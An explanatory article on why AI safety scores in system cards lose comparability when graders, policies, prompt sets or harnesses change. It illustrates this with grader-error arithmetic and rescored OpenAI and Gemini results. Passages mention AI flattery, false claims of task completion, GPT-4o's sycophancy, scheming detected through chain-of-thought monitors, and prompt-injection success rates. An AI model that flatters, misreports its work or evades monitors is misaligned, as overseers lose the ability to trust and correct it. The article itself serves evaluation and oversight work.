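# Keeping AI safety scores comparable when graders and evaluation tools change

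## What a safety score consists of

A safety score is a number that summarises how often an AI model behaves acceptably in a test. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish these scores in the report that accompanies a new model, called a system card or, at Google, a model card. Independent evaluators also publish them. Readers use the scores to judge whether a model is safer than its predecessor or a competitor's model. The comparison is sound only if the same test produced both scores, but the tests often differ.

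OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a typical score, not_unsafe, which is the share of a model's answers that do not break the relevant OpenAI policy. A not_unsafe of 0.995 means that 995 of every 1,000 answers passed, a violation rate of 0.5%.

### One prompt, from question to score

Suppose a safety test contains a prompt in which a user asks how to open a neighbour's locked door. A program called the harness sends the prompt to the target model, the model being tested. The model declines to give instructions but explains in general terms how a pin lock works.

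The harness then sends the prompt and the answer to a grader, which can be a person, a classifier, or a second language model with instructions. The grader applies a written policy to decide whether the answer passes. The general explanation passes if the policy forbids only instructions that would enable a break-in, but fails if the policy forbids any information about defeating locks.

When the grader is a language model, it writes its verdict as text, so a small piece of code, the parser, extracts "safe" or "unsafe" from it. The harness repeats this for every prompt, and a scoring rule turns the verdicts into a rate. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) follows the same process in its *OpenAI Moderation* test. It collects responses to a set of unsafe prompts, has a judge mark each response Safe or Unsafe, and reports the fraction marked Safe.

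An evaluation version is one fixed combination of prompts, policy text, harness, grader and scoring rule. Different versions can share a name. HarmBench, a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests, has at least two versions, as a Stanford group notes in AIMS's *HarmBench*. The original wraps each request in 16 attack methods and grades the answers with its own classifier, which is based on the language model Llama 2. The HELM Safety leaderboard, also from Stanford, sends each request directly and uses a different classifier. A model's HarmBench score therefore means little unless readers know who ran the test. Harness settings can also differ between versions. According to AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, HELM ran that benchmark without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), while the original evaluation tested each model under two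 set-ups.

The parser can seriously distort results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of language-model graders debated which of two answers was better. When the parser could not read a verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. Accuracy changed by as much as 0.317 between the first round and the last. Yang and colleagues could not tell how much of that change came from the debate rather than from parsing failures, because the software had saved neither the raw outputs nor a record of the failures.

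A safety score also depends on how the scoring rule treats items the grader never judged. According to the documentation for *safety_refusal*, a benchmark from the software company DataRobot, a content filter sometimes blocks the request to the grader. DataRobot marks such items inconclusive instead of giving them a zero. If 1,000 prompts produce 900 safe verdicts, 60 unsafe verdicts and 40 blocked items, the score is 93.8% with the blocked items left out and 90.0% with them counted as failures.

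### Which changes an outsider can see

The disallowed-content section of the GPT-5 card, where not_unsafe appears, is a fair example of how much a reader learns about each part.

| Part | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The names and general character of two prompt sets |
| Policy text | That a "relevant OpenAI policy" applies, without a version |
| Harness | Nothing about software or settings |
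| Grader model | That OpenAI uses "LLM-based grading models", without their names |
| Grader instructions | Nothing |
| Answer parser | Nothing |
| Scoring rule | The name and meaning of the metric, but not the treatment of unreadable verdicts |

Readers can easily notice a new prompt set when it has a new name. OpenAI announced in the card that its older Standard set had become saturated, meaning that recent models scored almost perfectly on it, and that it would soon publish only the harder Production Benchmarks. Readers can't tell that a grader has changed or a policy has been reworded unless the developer reports it. OpenAI disclosed more for a test of factual accuracy in the same card, naming its o3 model as the grader and printing the exact grading prompts in an appendix.

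Outsiders sometimes learn of a harness problem only from a correction. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026. On September 22 it revised the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because the earlier runs had been misconfigured.

Developers have good reasons to change their tests. OpenAI explained on its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with safety results, that it regularly updates its methods because older ones stop showing meaningful differences between models, as eWeek reported when the page launched. These changes make scores harder to compare over time. The main metric in the Astra card is now "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its responses. OpenAI warns in the card that policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that readers should generally not compare the new results directly with scores from earlier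 cards.

### People, classifiers and language models as graders

Human graders read the answer and judge it against the policy. They can notice things that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out. When gpt-5-main, one of the GPT-5 models, did worse than its predecessor on sexual/exploitative content, OpenAI researchers reviewed the outputs by hand and concluded that they violated the policy but were of low severity. But human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another.

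A trained classifier is a model that has learned one labelling task from examples. It learns its policy from the labels in its training data, so a developer who changes the policy has to relabel examples and retrain the classifier. This is inconvenient, but it helps keep scores comparable, because the classifier applies the same policy until someone replaces its file.

A language-model grader receives the written policy and the answer, and produces a verdict. The developer can change the policy by editing a paragraph. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the trade-off for a model that classifies content directly from a written policy. A dedicated classifier may still perform better on more complex risks, and the language model can take a lot of time and computing power. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that its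 policy-reading model should assess.

Scores from a language-model grader can lose comparability in more ways than scores from a classifier, because the grader's model, instructions, policy text and parser can each change separately.

### Snapshots and moving names

The same model name can refer to different releases over time. Some names identify a snapshot, which is a dated, fixed release. Others point to the newest release, so models tested under the same name in March and in June may behave differently. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn a new version of GPT-4o because of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and had also changed the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. Anyone who tested "GPT-4o" that spring needed to record which version they tested.

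Scores for older models in new system cards raise the same problem. In the GPT-5 and Astra cards, OpenAI cautions that the figures for previously released models come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures at launch.

Even a dated release may not be specific enough, because developers add other safeguards around a model. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several configurations under one model name for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant without the system-level classifiers rarely refused the requests in one test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused all of them.

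All of this applies to graders too. If a harness calls its grader by a name that can later point to a different model, the grader can change between two runs even if the evaluation team changes nothing.

### The evaluation as a measuring instrument

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with instruments that change. The third edition of its standard dictionary, the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012), defines the measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured", which can differ from what the device reads. If the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C and the room is at 23 °C, even a perfect ruler gives a length that needs correction.

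The measurand of a safety score, meaning the quantity it is meant to measure, could be the share of answers that break a particular policy when a particular model is given a particular set of prompts. Published definitions are often looser. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its catalogue of AI metrics, defines "Compliance Rate" as the percentage of input prompts that a model complies with. This definition leaves open who decides what counts as complying, and by what standard.

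The JCGM defines a measuring instrument as a "device used for making measurements", alone or together with supplementary devices. A measuring system is the full set of instruments and other equipment that produces the values. On this reading, the grader is an instrument, and the evaluation version is the measuring system that contains it.

JCGM defines measurement error as the "measured quantity value minus a reference quantity value". It divides this error into random error, which varies unpredictably between repetitions, and systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging over repeated runs shrinks random error, but it doesn't remove the systematic error from a grader that is too strict in every run.

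The analogy is imperfect because "safe" and "unsafe" are categories without magnitude, which the vocabulary calls nominal properties. In the third edition, measurement excludes nominal properties but includes counting, so a single verdict is not a measurement in the strict sense, but the share of answers with that verdict is. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote in April 2026, adds a chapter on nominal properties and calls the process of determining them "examination". According to the minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), a workshop of its uncertainty working group in November 2025 pointed to the relevance of uncertainty in AI classification and examination tasks.

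### How grader errors enter the score

A grader can err by passing an answer that breaks the policy or by flagging one that does not. Its sensitivity is the share of answers that break the policy that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes.

Let p be the true violation rate. Violating answers make up a share p of the total, and the grader flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Acceptable answers make up the remaining 1 − p, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. The rate that the evaluation reports is the sum of the two:

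observed violation rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a target model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 break the policy, so p is 5%. Two graders assess the same answers.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Violating answers flagged (of 500) | 450 | 475 |
| Acceptable answers flagged (of 9,500) | 190 | 475 |
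| Observed violation rate | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| not_unsafe | 0.936 | 0.905 |

Replacing grader A with grader B raises the reported violation rate by almost half, even though the model and its answers are unchanged. In metrological terms, A has a systematic error of +1.4 percentage points and B one of +4.5. Yet B could look like the better grader, because it catches more violations and the average of its two figures is 0.95, compared with 0.94 for A.

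Specificity matters so much here because acceptable answers outnumber violating ones by 19 to 1. Per 10,000 answers, losing one percentage point of specificity adds 95 false alarms, while losing one point of sensitivity removes 5 correct flags. A's two kinds of mistake would cancel out only if it raised exactly 50 false alarms to match its 50 missed violations, which requires a specificity of about 99.5%.

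False alarms also set a minimum for the reported violation rate. With grader B, a model that never broke the policy would still show a rate of 5%. Changing graders can also hide real progress. If a developer cuts the true rate from 5% to 3% and moves from grader A to grader B at the same time, the reported rate rises from 6.4% to 7.7%.

Real scores are often in the range where a small change in the grader's specificity matters. On jailbreak prompts (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) about non-violent crime, OpenAI reported not_unsafe scores of 0.995 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.985 for o3. Both scores come from the same card, so a change of grader between cards does not explain the gap. But if two such scores came from different cards, a difference of one percentage point in the graders' specificity would be enough to produce a gap of about that size.

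A very high score limits how many false alarms the grader can have raised. On violence prompts, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.999, so the grader flagged only one answer in a thousand, whether rightly or wrongly. The score doesn't show the grader's sensitivity, since a grader that missed most violations could give the same result. On harder test sets, sensitivity matters more relative to specificity. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.724 on threatening hate content in the Production Benchmarks, a violation rate of 27.6%. If the true rate is close to that, a one-point change in specificity moves the score only about 2.6 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity.

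A developer that knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct the observed rate, but these cannot be worked out from a single agreement figure. OpenAI compared its factual-accuracy grader with human reviewers and found 75% agreement, which is consistent with many pairs of sensitivity and specificity. Agreement is even less informative when violations are rare. If the true rate is 5%, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time.

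A grader's sensitivity and specificity also depend on the answers it grades, because borderline answers are harder to grade than flat refusals. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, whereas it trained the GPT-5 models to give as much help as the policy permits. If the GPT-5 models' partial answers are borderline more often, the same grader may have a different specificity for them than for o3, and some of the difference between the models' scores will then come from the grader.

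## When two scores measure the same thing

In the example above, graders A and B gave violation rates of 6.4% and 9.5% for the same 10,000 answers. Readers can compare these scores if they know each grader's sensitivity and specificity, because they can then calculate the true rate of 5% from either score. Without that information, they would think that one model is much worse than the other.

Two safety scores are comparable if they estimate the same measurand and the reader knows how their instruments differ. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high is still usable if the cook knows about the error. But no correction helps if the scores measure different things. A violation rate on weapons questions isn't comparable to one on self-harm questions, even if the same harness and grader produced both.

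### Model, instrument and measurand

A score can change because the object, the instrument or the measurand (the quantity being measured) has changed. The object is the target model, which changes with new training or a new snapshot. The instrument is the grader and the harness. The measurand depends on the policy, the categories, and the population of prompts that the score is supposed to represent. Readers tend to attribute any change in the score to the model.

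Changes to policy text are hard to classify, because the text both defines what counts as a violation and instructs a language-model grader. Suppose a policy forbids instructions for picking locks, and an engineer adds one line to it. An example that helps the grader recognise such instructions would improve the instrument without changing the measurand, but a line that also forbids general explanations of locks would change the measurand.

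System prompts raise a similar problem. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports some results both through its API, with no added instructions, and on claude.ai, where a system prompt applies. One test measures how often a model acknowledges other points of view when it answers political requests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Claude Sonnet 5 through the API (41.4% against 45.7%) but more often on claude.ai (60.2% against 52.9%). The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the setting, so the definition of the measurand has to include the setting.

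### Definitional uncertainty

If the ends of a steel rod are slightly uneven, "the length of the rod" doesn't specify which points to measure between. The JCGM's vocabulary calls this definitional uncertainty, the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured. No instrument can reduce the total uncertainty below it.

"Harmful answer" is much vaguer than "length". Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 break the policy on any reasonable reading and 950 are plainly acceptable. The other 30 are like the general explanation of a pin lock, and the policy doesn't settle them. The violation rate is then anywhere from 2% to 5%. If one expert grader counted none of the 30 as violations and another counted them all, they would report 2% and 5%, and neither would have misread the policy. Only a more detailed policy can narrow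 the range, but a policy that settles the 30 answers defines a new measurand, so its scores are somewhat less comparable with older ones.

Published policies leave plenty of room for interpretation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus among the content the company's policies aim to prevent. Experts can disagree about whether a consensus exists. The consensus can also shift, which changes the measurand even if nobody edits the policy.

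An unclear definition matters less when the same grader scores two models, because it will probably treat ambiguous answers similarly for both. It matters more when two developers each interpret the definition in their own way. A gap of one percentage point between their scores could then come entirely from the 30 ambiguous answers.

### Four difficult changes

Suppose a developer finds that grader A flags too many acceptable answers, and raises its specificity from 0.98 to 0.995. If the true violation rate is 5%, the reported rate falls from 6.4% to about 5.0%, even though the policy and prompts are unchanged. The old and new scores remain comparable if the developer publishes the sensitivity and specificity of both versions, or runs the repaired grader on the old answers. This holds only if the removed flags were mistakes. If a careful reader of the old policy would have flagged those answers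 too, the developer has relaxed the policy without saying so. A team that checks only flagged answers for errors will also never find the violations the grader missed, so its repairs will tend to lower the reported rate.

When a new policy permits something the old one prohibited, the score no longer measures the same thing. Suppose 120 of the 500 violating answers contain drug dosage information that the new policy allows. The true rate drops from 5% to 3.8%, although the answers are the same. The old score is still correct under the old policy. The developer can still compare two models under a single policy, either by regrading the old model's stored answers under the new policy or by grading the new model under the old one. These two comparisons may give opposite results. A model trained to follow the new policy will give dosage information freely, so it may look worse than its predecessor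 under the old policy and better under the new one. Scores for categories that the policy change didn't affect remain comparable.

Harder prompts also change the measurand, because the score now describes a different population of requests. Two models that scored 99.7% and 99.8% on a saturated set might score 80% and 90% on its replacement. Comparisons within each set are still valid, but a comparison across the sets doesn't measure progress. Running one old model on both sets shows how far that model's score moves, but another model's score may move by a different amount. If the developer picked the new prompts because the previous model failed on them, that model starts at a disadvantage and the new model's gain will look too large. A fresh sample of prompts from the same population, however, leaves the measurand unchanged and adds only sampling error.

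When a developer splits a category in two, readers can sometimes recover the old score exactly. Suppose a hate category with 400 prompts has a violation rate of 4.5%, and the developer divides it into 100 prompts about threats, with a rate of 12%, and 300 others, with a rate of 2%. Weighting the new rates by the number of prompts gives 4.5% again, while a simple average gives 7%. Readers need to know the prompt counts, that every old prompt went into exactly one new category, and that the policy did not change.

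A headline score that averages over categories can still change, even though no verdict on any answer has changed. If the nine other categories each have a rate of 1%, the average rises from 1.35% over ten categories before the split to 2.09% over eleven after it, because hate content now counts twice.

### Google's relative scores

Google DeepMind warns in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that the card's results come from improved evaluations and are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier Gemini cards. The company says it keeps refining its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and negatives, and updates its query sets to keep them balanced. Refining the evaluations changes the instrument, while updating the query sets can change what is being measured, since a new balance of prompts represents a different population.

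The card reports each result as a change relative to an earlier model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, and gives no violation rates. On automated tests, where a plus sign means more violations, text safety changed by +0.10 percentage points, multilingual safety by +0.11 and image-to-text safety by −0.33.

This method preserves a good deal, provided that Google ran both models on the same improved version, as the wording implies. The formula for the observed violation rate shows why. If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, its false-alarm floor appears in both rates and drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

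observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The multiplier is 0.88 for grader A and 0.90 for grader B. If the true rate falls from 5% to 3%, the measured rate falls by 1.76 percentage points with A and 1.80 with B. The two graders' estimates of how often the first model breaks the policy differ by about three points, but their estimates of how much the second model improved differ by only 0.04 points.

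The method doesn't show the level of the score, so a two-point drop could be from 3% to 1% or from 40% to 38%. Readers can't compare either result with another developer's score.

Each card for Google's smaller Flash models uses a recent predecessor as its baseline, so a reader might add up the changes from successive cards. The cards are, in order, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The table shows the changes in percentage points, and lower is better in every column.

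| New model | Baseline | Text safety | Multilingual safety | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

The last three multilingual figures add up to −0.53, which would make Gemini 3.8 Flash about half a point safer than 3.5 Flash in languages other than English. The cards don't support that conclusion. Call three successive models X, Y and Z, and suppose that the first card used evaluation version 1 and the second used version 2. The sum is then

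(Y₁ − X₁) + (Z₂ − Y₂)

The reader wants Z₂ − X₂, the change from X to Z on one version. Adding the two reported changes gives this only if the step from X to Y is the same size on both versions, and new prompts can easily change it. Suppose X and Y have violation rates of 4% and 2% on the old prompts, while X, Y and Z have rates of 20%, 12% and 9% on harder ones. The two cards would report changes of −2 and −3 percentage points, which add up to −5, but the real change from X to Z on the harder prompts is −11.

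The direction of a change is more reliable than its size. Unjustified refusals rose in four cards in a row, which is some evidence that Flash models have become slightly more likely to turn down acceptable borderline requests. But the increases are small, and the cards give no margins of error. Google described unjustified refusals as low in all four cards, and a slow rise is easy to overlook when the baseline changes with every release.

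Google's warning is of limited help in working out what changed, because its wording is identical in all seven Gemini cards discussed here, from November 2025 to September 2026. Each time, it refers to results "reported below", although the table is above it. Readers can't tell whether a given card followed a major revision of the prompts or a minor repair to a grader. Google also doesn't explain smaller differences between the cards. The 3.7 Flash card describes the tone test as covering a model's refusals, while the 3.8 Flash card describes it as covering a model's responses. If the new word reflects a new test, the score now also covers answers that aren't refusals. A footnote in the 3.8 Flash card also describes the tone result as a comparison with Gemini 3 Flash, but the column heading names 3.7 Flash.

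Google also reviews flagged content by hand, and reports in all seven cards that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This is reassuring about severity, but it also means that an unknown part of a figure such as +5.4 may come from the grader.

Google is more precise about its tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. It judges these against the capability thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. The 3 Pro card cites the September 2025 edition and the 3.7 Flash card cites the April 2026 edition, so readers can see that the definitions may have changed. The 3 Pro card treats machine-learning research and misalignment as separate domains, while the 3.7 Flash card combines them and adds a new type of threshold, the tracked capability level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) puts both subjects under "Loss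 of Control". "Threshold not reached" may therefore refer to different thresholds in two of these documents. An edition date on the content-safety tests would also alert readers to possible changes in those definitions.

### Anthropic's side-by-side scores

Anthropic usually publishes the scores themselves and sets a new model beside earlier ones, so readers can see both the level and the change. On its test of political even-handedness, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposing perspectives, Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% through the API and Sonnet 5 scored 86.2%. If Sonnet 5 later appears with a different score, readers can notice the difference, which would suggest that something in the test had changed. OpenAI's cards allow the same check. The summary of Anthropic's test describes the grader only as another Claude model, so readers who rely on it couldn't trace such a difference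 to a new grader.

In one Anthropic evaluation, an AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task. Anthropic scores every behaviour in every session, including sessions that offer little opportunity for it, so it recommends using the scores mainly to rank models against one another. The size of each score depends heavily on the mix of sessions. If only a tenth of them give a model any occasion to flatter, the score will greatly understate how often it flatters when it has the chance.

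Even scores in a single chart can measure different things. Anthropic compared its models with other developers' on a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads. Attackers succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases overall. The rate was 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. The overall scores for three of the outside models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, leave out the screen-based tests. Without those tests, Haiku's overall rate would be between 0.2% and 4.0%. Anthropic states the omission next to the chart, so readers who notice this can compare the models on the tests they share.

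### Improving a test without losing the comparison

Some developers reuse the same test for new models. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company reused the refusal evaluation from its earlier Grok 4 card. This makes the scores easier to compare, provided that the grader and policy also stayed the same.

A serious objection to making this a general rule is that it would leave the public with scores that are comparable but wrong or uninformative. A developer that knows its grader raises false alarms shouldn't keep publishing wrong figures to preserve a series. Nor should it have to keep a saturated test, or a policy written for chatbots that misses the harm an agent can do.

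Comparability rarely requires freezing tests, though the objection to freezing them is right. A developer can introduce the better version and score the previous model on it too, as Google already appears to do for its relative figures. It can also run the old version once more on the new model. With both models scored on both versions, readers can see how much each model's score changed with the test, and whether the new model's advantage depends on the version. Later releases need only the new version. This requires one extra round of testing at each revision and a note of what changed. Statistical methods for linking versions can reduce the work.

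An overlap isn't always possible, because the developer may have retired the old model or may be able to run only a later snapshot of it. A new grader can still score the old model's stored answers, but the developer can't use them to see how that model would have handled new prompts. If a test turns out to have measured the wrong thing, its old scores aren't worth preserving, and the developer should withdraw them and explain the error.

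## The same models rescored in successive OpenAI system cards

OpenAI prints scores for earlier models beside those of each new one, so the reasoning model gpt-5.1-thinking has four sets of not_unsafe scores on the Production Benchmarks, the harder of the two prompt sets in the GPT-5 card. These appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025); *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which introduced GPT-5.2; *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026); and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026).

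| gpt-5.1-thinking | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit | 0.860 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.990 |
| Violent illicit | 0.934 | – | 0.959 | 0.955 |
| Violence | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.855 | 0.800 |
| Hate | 0.839 | 0.824 | 0.841 | 0.808 |
| Harassment | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Sexual | 0.895 | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.901 | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.916 |
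| Self-harm | 0.958 and 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.926 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Personal data | 1.000 | 0.931 | – | – |

The December card has one row labelled only "Illicit". It appears to be the non-violent category, because a related model, gpt-5.1-instant, has the same score in that row as in November's non-violent row.

Most rows change by a few points, but two change much more. The violation rate for violence rose from 7% to 20% in five months. The rate for non-violent illicit requests, such as help with fraud or theft, fell from 16.3% to 1.0% in the seven weeks between the March and April cards.

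The next model, gpt-5.2-thinking, shows similar shifts. The last column gives its successor, gpt-5.4-thinking, whose scores are identical in March and April.

| | 5.2, Dec 2025 | 5.2, Mar 2026 | 5.2, Apr 2026 | 5.4, Mar and Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Violent illicit | – | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| Violence | 0.953 | 0.909 | 0.877 | 0.831 |
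| Hate | 0.923 | 0.979 | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Harassment | 0.859 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.790 |
| Sexual | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.966 |
| Self-harm | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.987 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

### Shifts as large as the gaps between models

Between March and April, gpt-5.2-thinking's nine scores shifted by a median of 2.1 percentage points. The median gap between gpt-5.2-thinking and its successor, gpt-5.4-thinking, was 1.6 points in the April card. Rescoring the older model therefore typically changed its score by more than that gap.

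This matters most to readers who compare scores from different cards. On violence, gpt-5.2-thinking scored 0.953 in the December card and GPT-5.5 scored 0.846 in the April card, an apparent decline of 10.7 points. Within the April card, the gap between the two models is 3.1 points.

Comparisons within one card hold up better than comparisons across cards, but rescoring can still reverse them. gpt-5.2-thinking matched or beat gpt-5.1-thinking in every category in all three cards that cover both, so it remained the safer of the two on these prompts after every rescoring. But its lead over gpt-5.4-thinking in March, by 3.6 points on hate and 2.5 on sexual content involving minors, became a deficit of 1.6 and 1.8 points in April. OpenAI also reported in March that gpt-5.4-thinking's 7.7-point improvement on non-violent illicit requests was statistically significant, but in April the gap was 0.7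 points.

### What could have moved the scores

Between March and April, the scores of gpt-5.1-thinking and gpt-5.2-thinking both rose on non-violent illicit requests (by 15.3 and 7.0 points) and fell on hate (by 3.3 and 5.2) and violence (by 5.5 and 3.2). OpenAI's standing explanation for such changes is that comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models and that evaluations are "subject to some variation". Model updates could have caused these changes, but both models would have had to shift in the same direction in all three categories within seven weeks. A change to the test is a simpler explanation, though the scores don't prove it.

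Chance explains the small shifts but not the largest one. With 200 prompts, a four-point shift like the one on harassment would not be unusual. Even with only 100 prompts per set, the rise from 0.837 to 0.990 on non-violent illicit requests would be about four standard errors, or four times the typical size of a chance difference.

Some scores stayed exactly the same. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a fresh run would be very unlikely to reproduce nine scores to three decimal places. OpenAI almost certainly copied gpt-5.4-thinking's March results into the April table, next to new results for the two older models. It seems to have done something similar in December, when all ten of gpt-5.1-instant's scores in the categories common to both cards matched November's.

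OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts in each category, but the number for personal data can be estimated from the scores. The thinking models scored 1.000, 0.966 and 0.931, which fit 29, 28 and 27 passes out of 29, so the set probably had 29 prompts or a multiple of 29. If it had 29, gpt-5.1-thinking's fall from 1.000 to 0.931 came from two answers.

The same arithmetic suggests that at least one dataset changed. In November, the extremism scores below 1.000 were 0.922, 0.978 and 0.989, which fit a set of 90 prompts. In April and May 2026, the scores below 1.000 were 0.925, 0.943 and 0.981, which fit a set of 53 prompts but not 90.

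A change of dataset may also explain the oddities in the March table. All four violence scores in April, including gpt-5.4-thinking's, which is the same in both cards, could come from a set of 65 or 130 prompts. But the March scores for the two older models, 0.855 and 0.909, could not come from a set of either size. OpenAI may have tested gpt-5.4-thinking on a newer set in March, printed older results beside it, and moved the older models to the newer set in April. This inference assumes that every prompt counts once and has a readable verdict. If OpenAI left out prompts without a verdict, the scores could differ without any change of dataset. OpenAI may also have based its March significance test on matched results that it didn't print.

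The published scores don't show whether the grader or the policy changed. A more permissive rule on illicit advice, a grader that raises fewer false alarms, or an easier set of prompts would each have raised the non-violent illicit scores. An outsider would need the same stored answers graded under both versions to tell these explanations apart.

### Errors that OpenAI traced to its graders

In a few cases OpenAI investigated and named the cause itself. In November it reported that gpt-5.1-thinking had regressed on self-harm prompts that include images, scoring 0.936 compared with its predecessor's 0.976. In December gpt-5.1-thinking still scored 0.936, and gpt-5.2-thinking scored 0.941. OpenAI then examined the failures by hand, found false positives caused by the grader, and promised to fix the problem in a later version.

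In March the two models scored 0.987 and 0.997. Their scores in the other image categories changed by at most 0.8 points, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI repaired the grader, although it didn't mention doing so. If so, most of the violations reported in December were false alarms, since the reported rate for gpt-5.2-thinking fell from 5.9% to 0.3%. The November regression may never have happened either. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the March card has no new score for gpt-5-thinking, the other model in the November comparison.

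The December card reports another grader problem, this time on a jailbreak test adapted from the public StrongReject benchmark, which puts known jailbreaks around harmful requests. gpt-5.2-instant scored 0.878, down from 0.976 for gpt-5.1-instant. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to an apparent regression on illicit requests, but did not say how many errors each caused.

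OpenAI also disclosed in December that it had removed StrongReject examples on which all its models were consistently safe. Removing prompts that a model always passes raises its failure rate, yet gpt-5.1-instant scored 0.976 in both November and December. Either OpenAI had already filtered the set in November, or the December table combines filtered and unfiltered results.

GPT-5.5's score on hate was 0.868 in April, 7.5 points below gpt-5.4-thinking's. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and that answering them does not violate its policies. It left the score in the table with an asterisk and the explanation, but gave no corrected figure. These false alarms seem to have affected GPT-5.5 more than its predecessor. GPT-5.5 may have been penalised for helpfully translating passages that the earlier model declined to translate,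 or the grader that scored gpt-5.4-thinking in March may have been more lenient.

### Two monitorability tests withdrawn

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI tests whether a second model, the monitor, can detect misbehaviour and other properties from the chain of thought. The score depends on both the monitor's verdict and that of an answer grader, which decides whether the behaviour occurred. If the two apply different standards, the score falls even when the monitor has read the chain of thought correctly.

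In the original March card, OpenAI reported that monitorability for gpt-5.4-thinking had improved over GPT-5 Thinking, to nearly 100%, on a group of tests for misaligned behaviour by agents. On April 24, OpenAI rewrote this part of the card's web version, using a new method to filter out noisy results. It compared the same two models but now reported a substantial regression on that group, all of it from one test, Anti-Scheming. It also reported an improvement on tests with impossible tasks, where it had originally reported a weakness.

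OpenAI reviewed samples by hand and concluded that much of the Anti-Scheming regression may come from a mismatch between the monitor, which checked for suspicious behaviour in general, and the answer grader, which checked for one specific failure. A second test, Memory, had a related problem. The chain of thought often showed the model using a hint, and the monitor flagged it, but the test counted the flag as a false alarm because the answer grader found no bias in the final answer. OpenAI withdrew both tests until it has better versions. This was reasonable, and the published explanation lets readers of the March card see which of its findings no longer stand.

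### HealthBench after an "updated implementation"

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. A grader checks each answer against criteria written for that conversation, and answers that meet more criteria score higher. In April, OpenAI announced that it was using an updated implementation and had recomputed the scores of earlier models. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported the same change for the faster Instant models. The table compares scores from before and after the change, without adjusting for answer length.

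| Model | Earlier score | Mean length (characters) | Recomputed score | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.0 | – | 64.2 | 4,222 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 63.3 | 2,676 | 60.7 | 2,645 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 62.6 | 3,311 | 55.7 | 2,275 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 48.2 | – | 50.8 | 2,208 |
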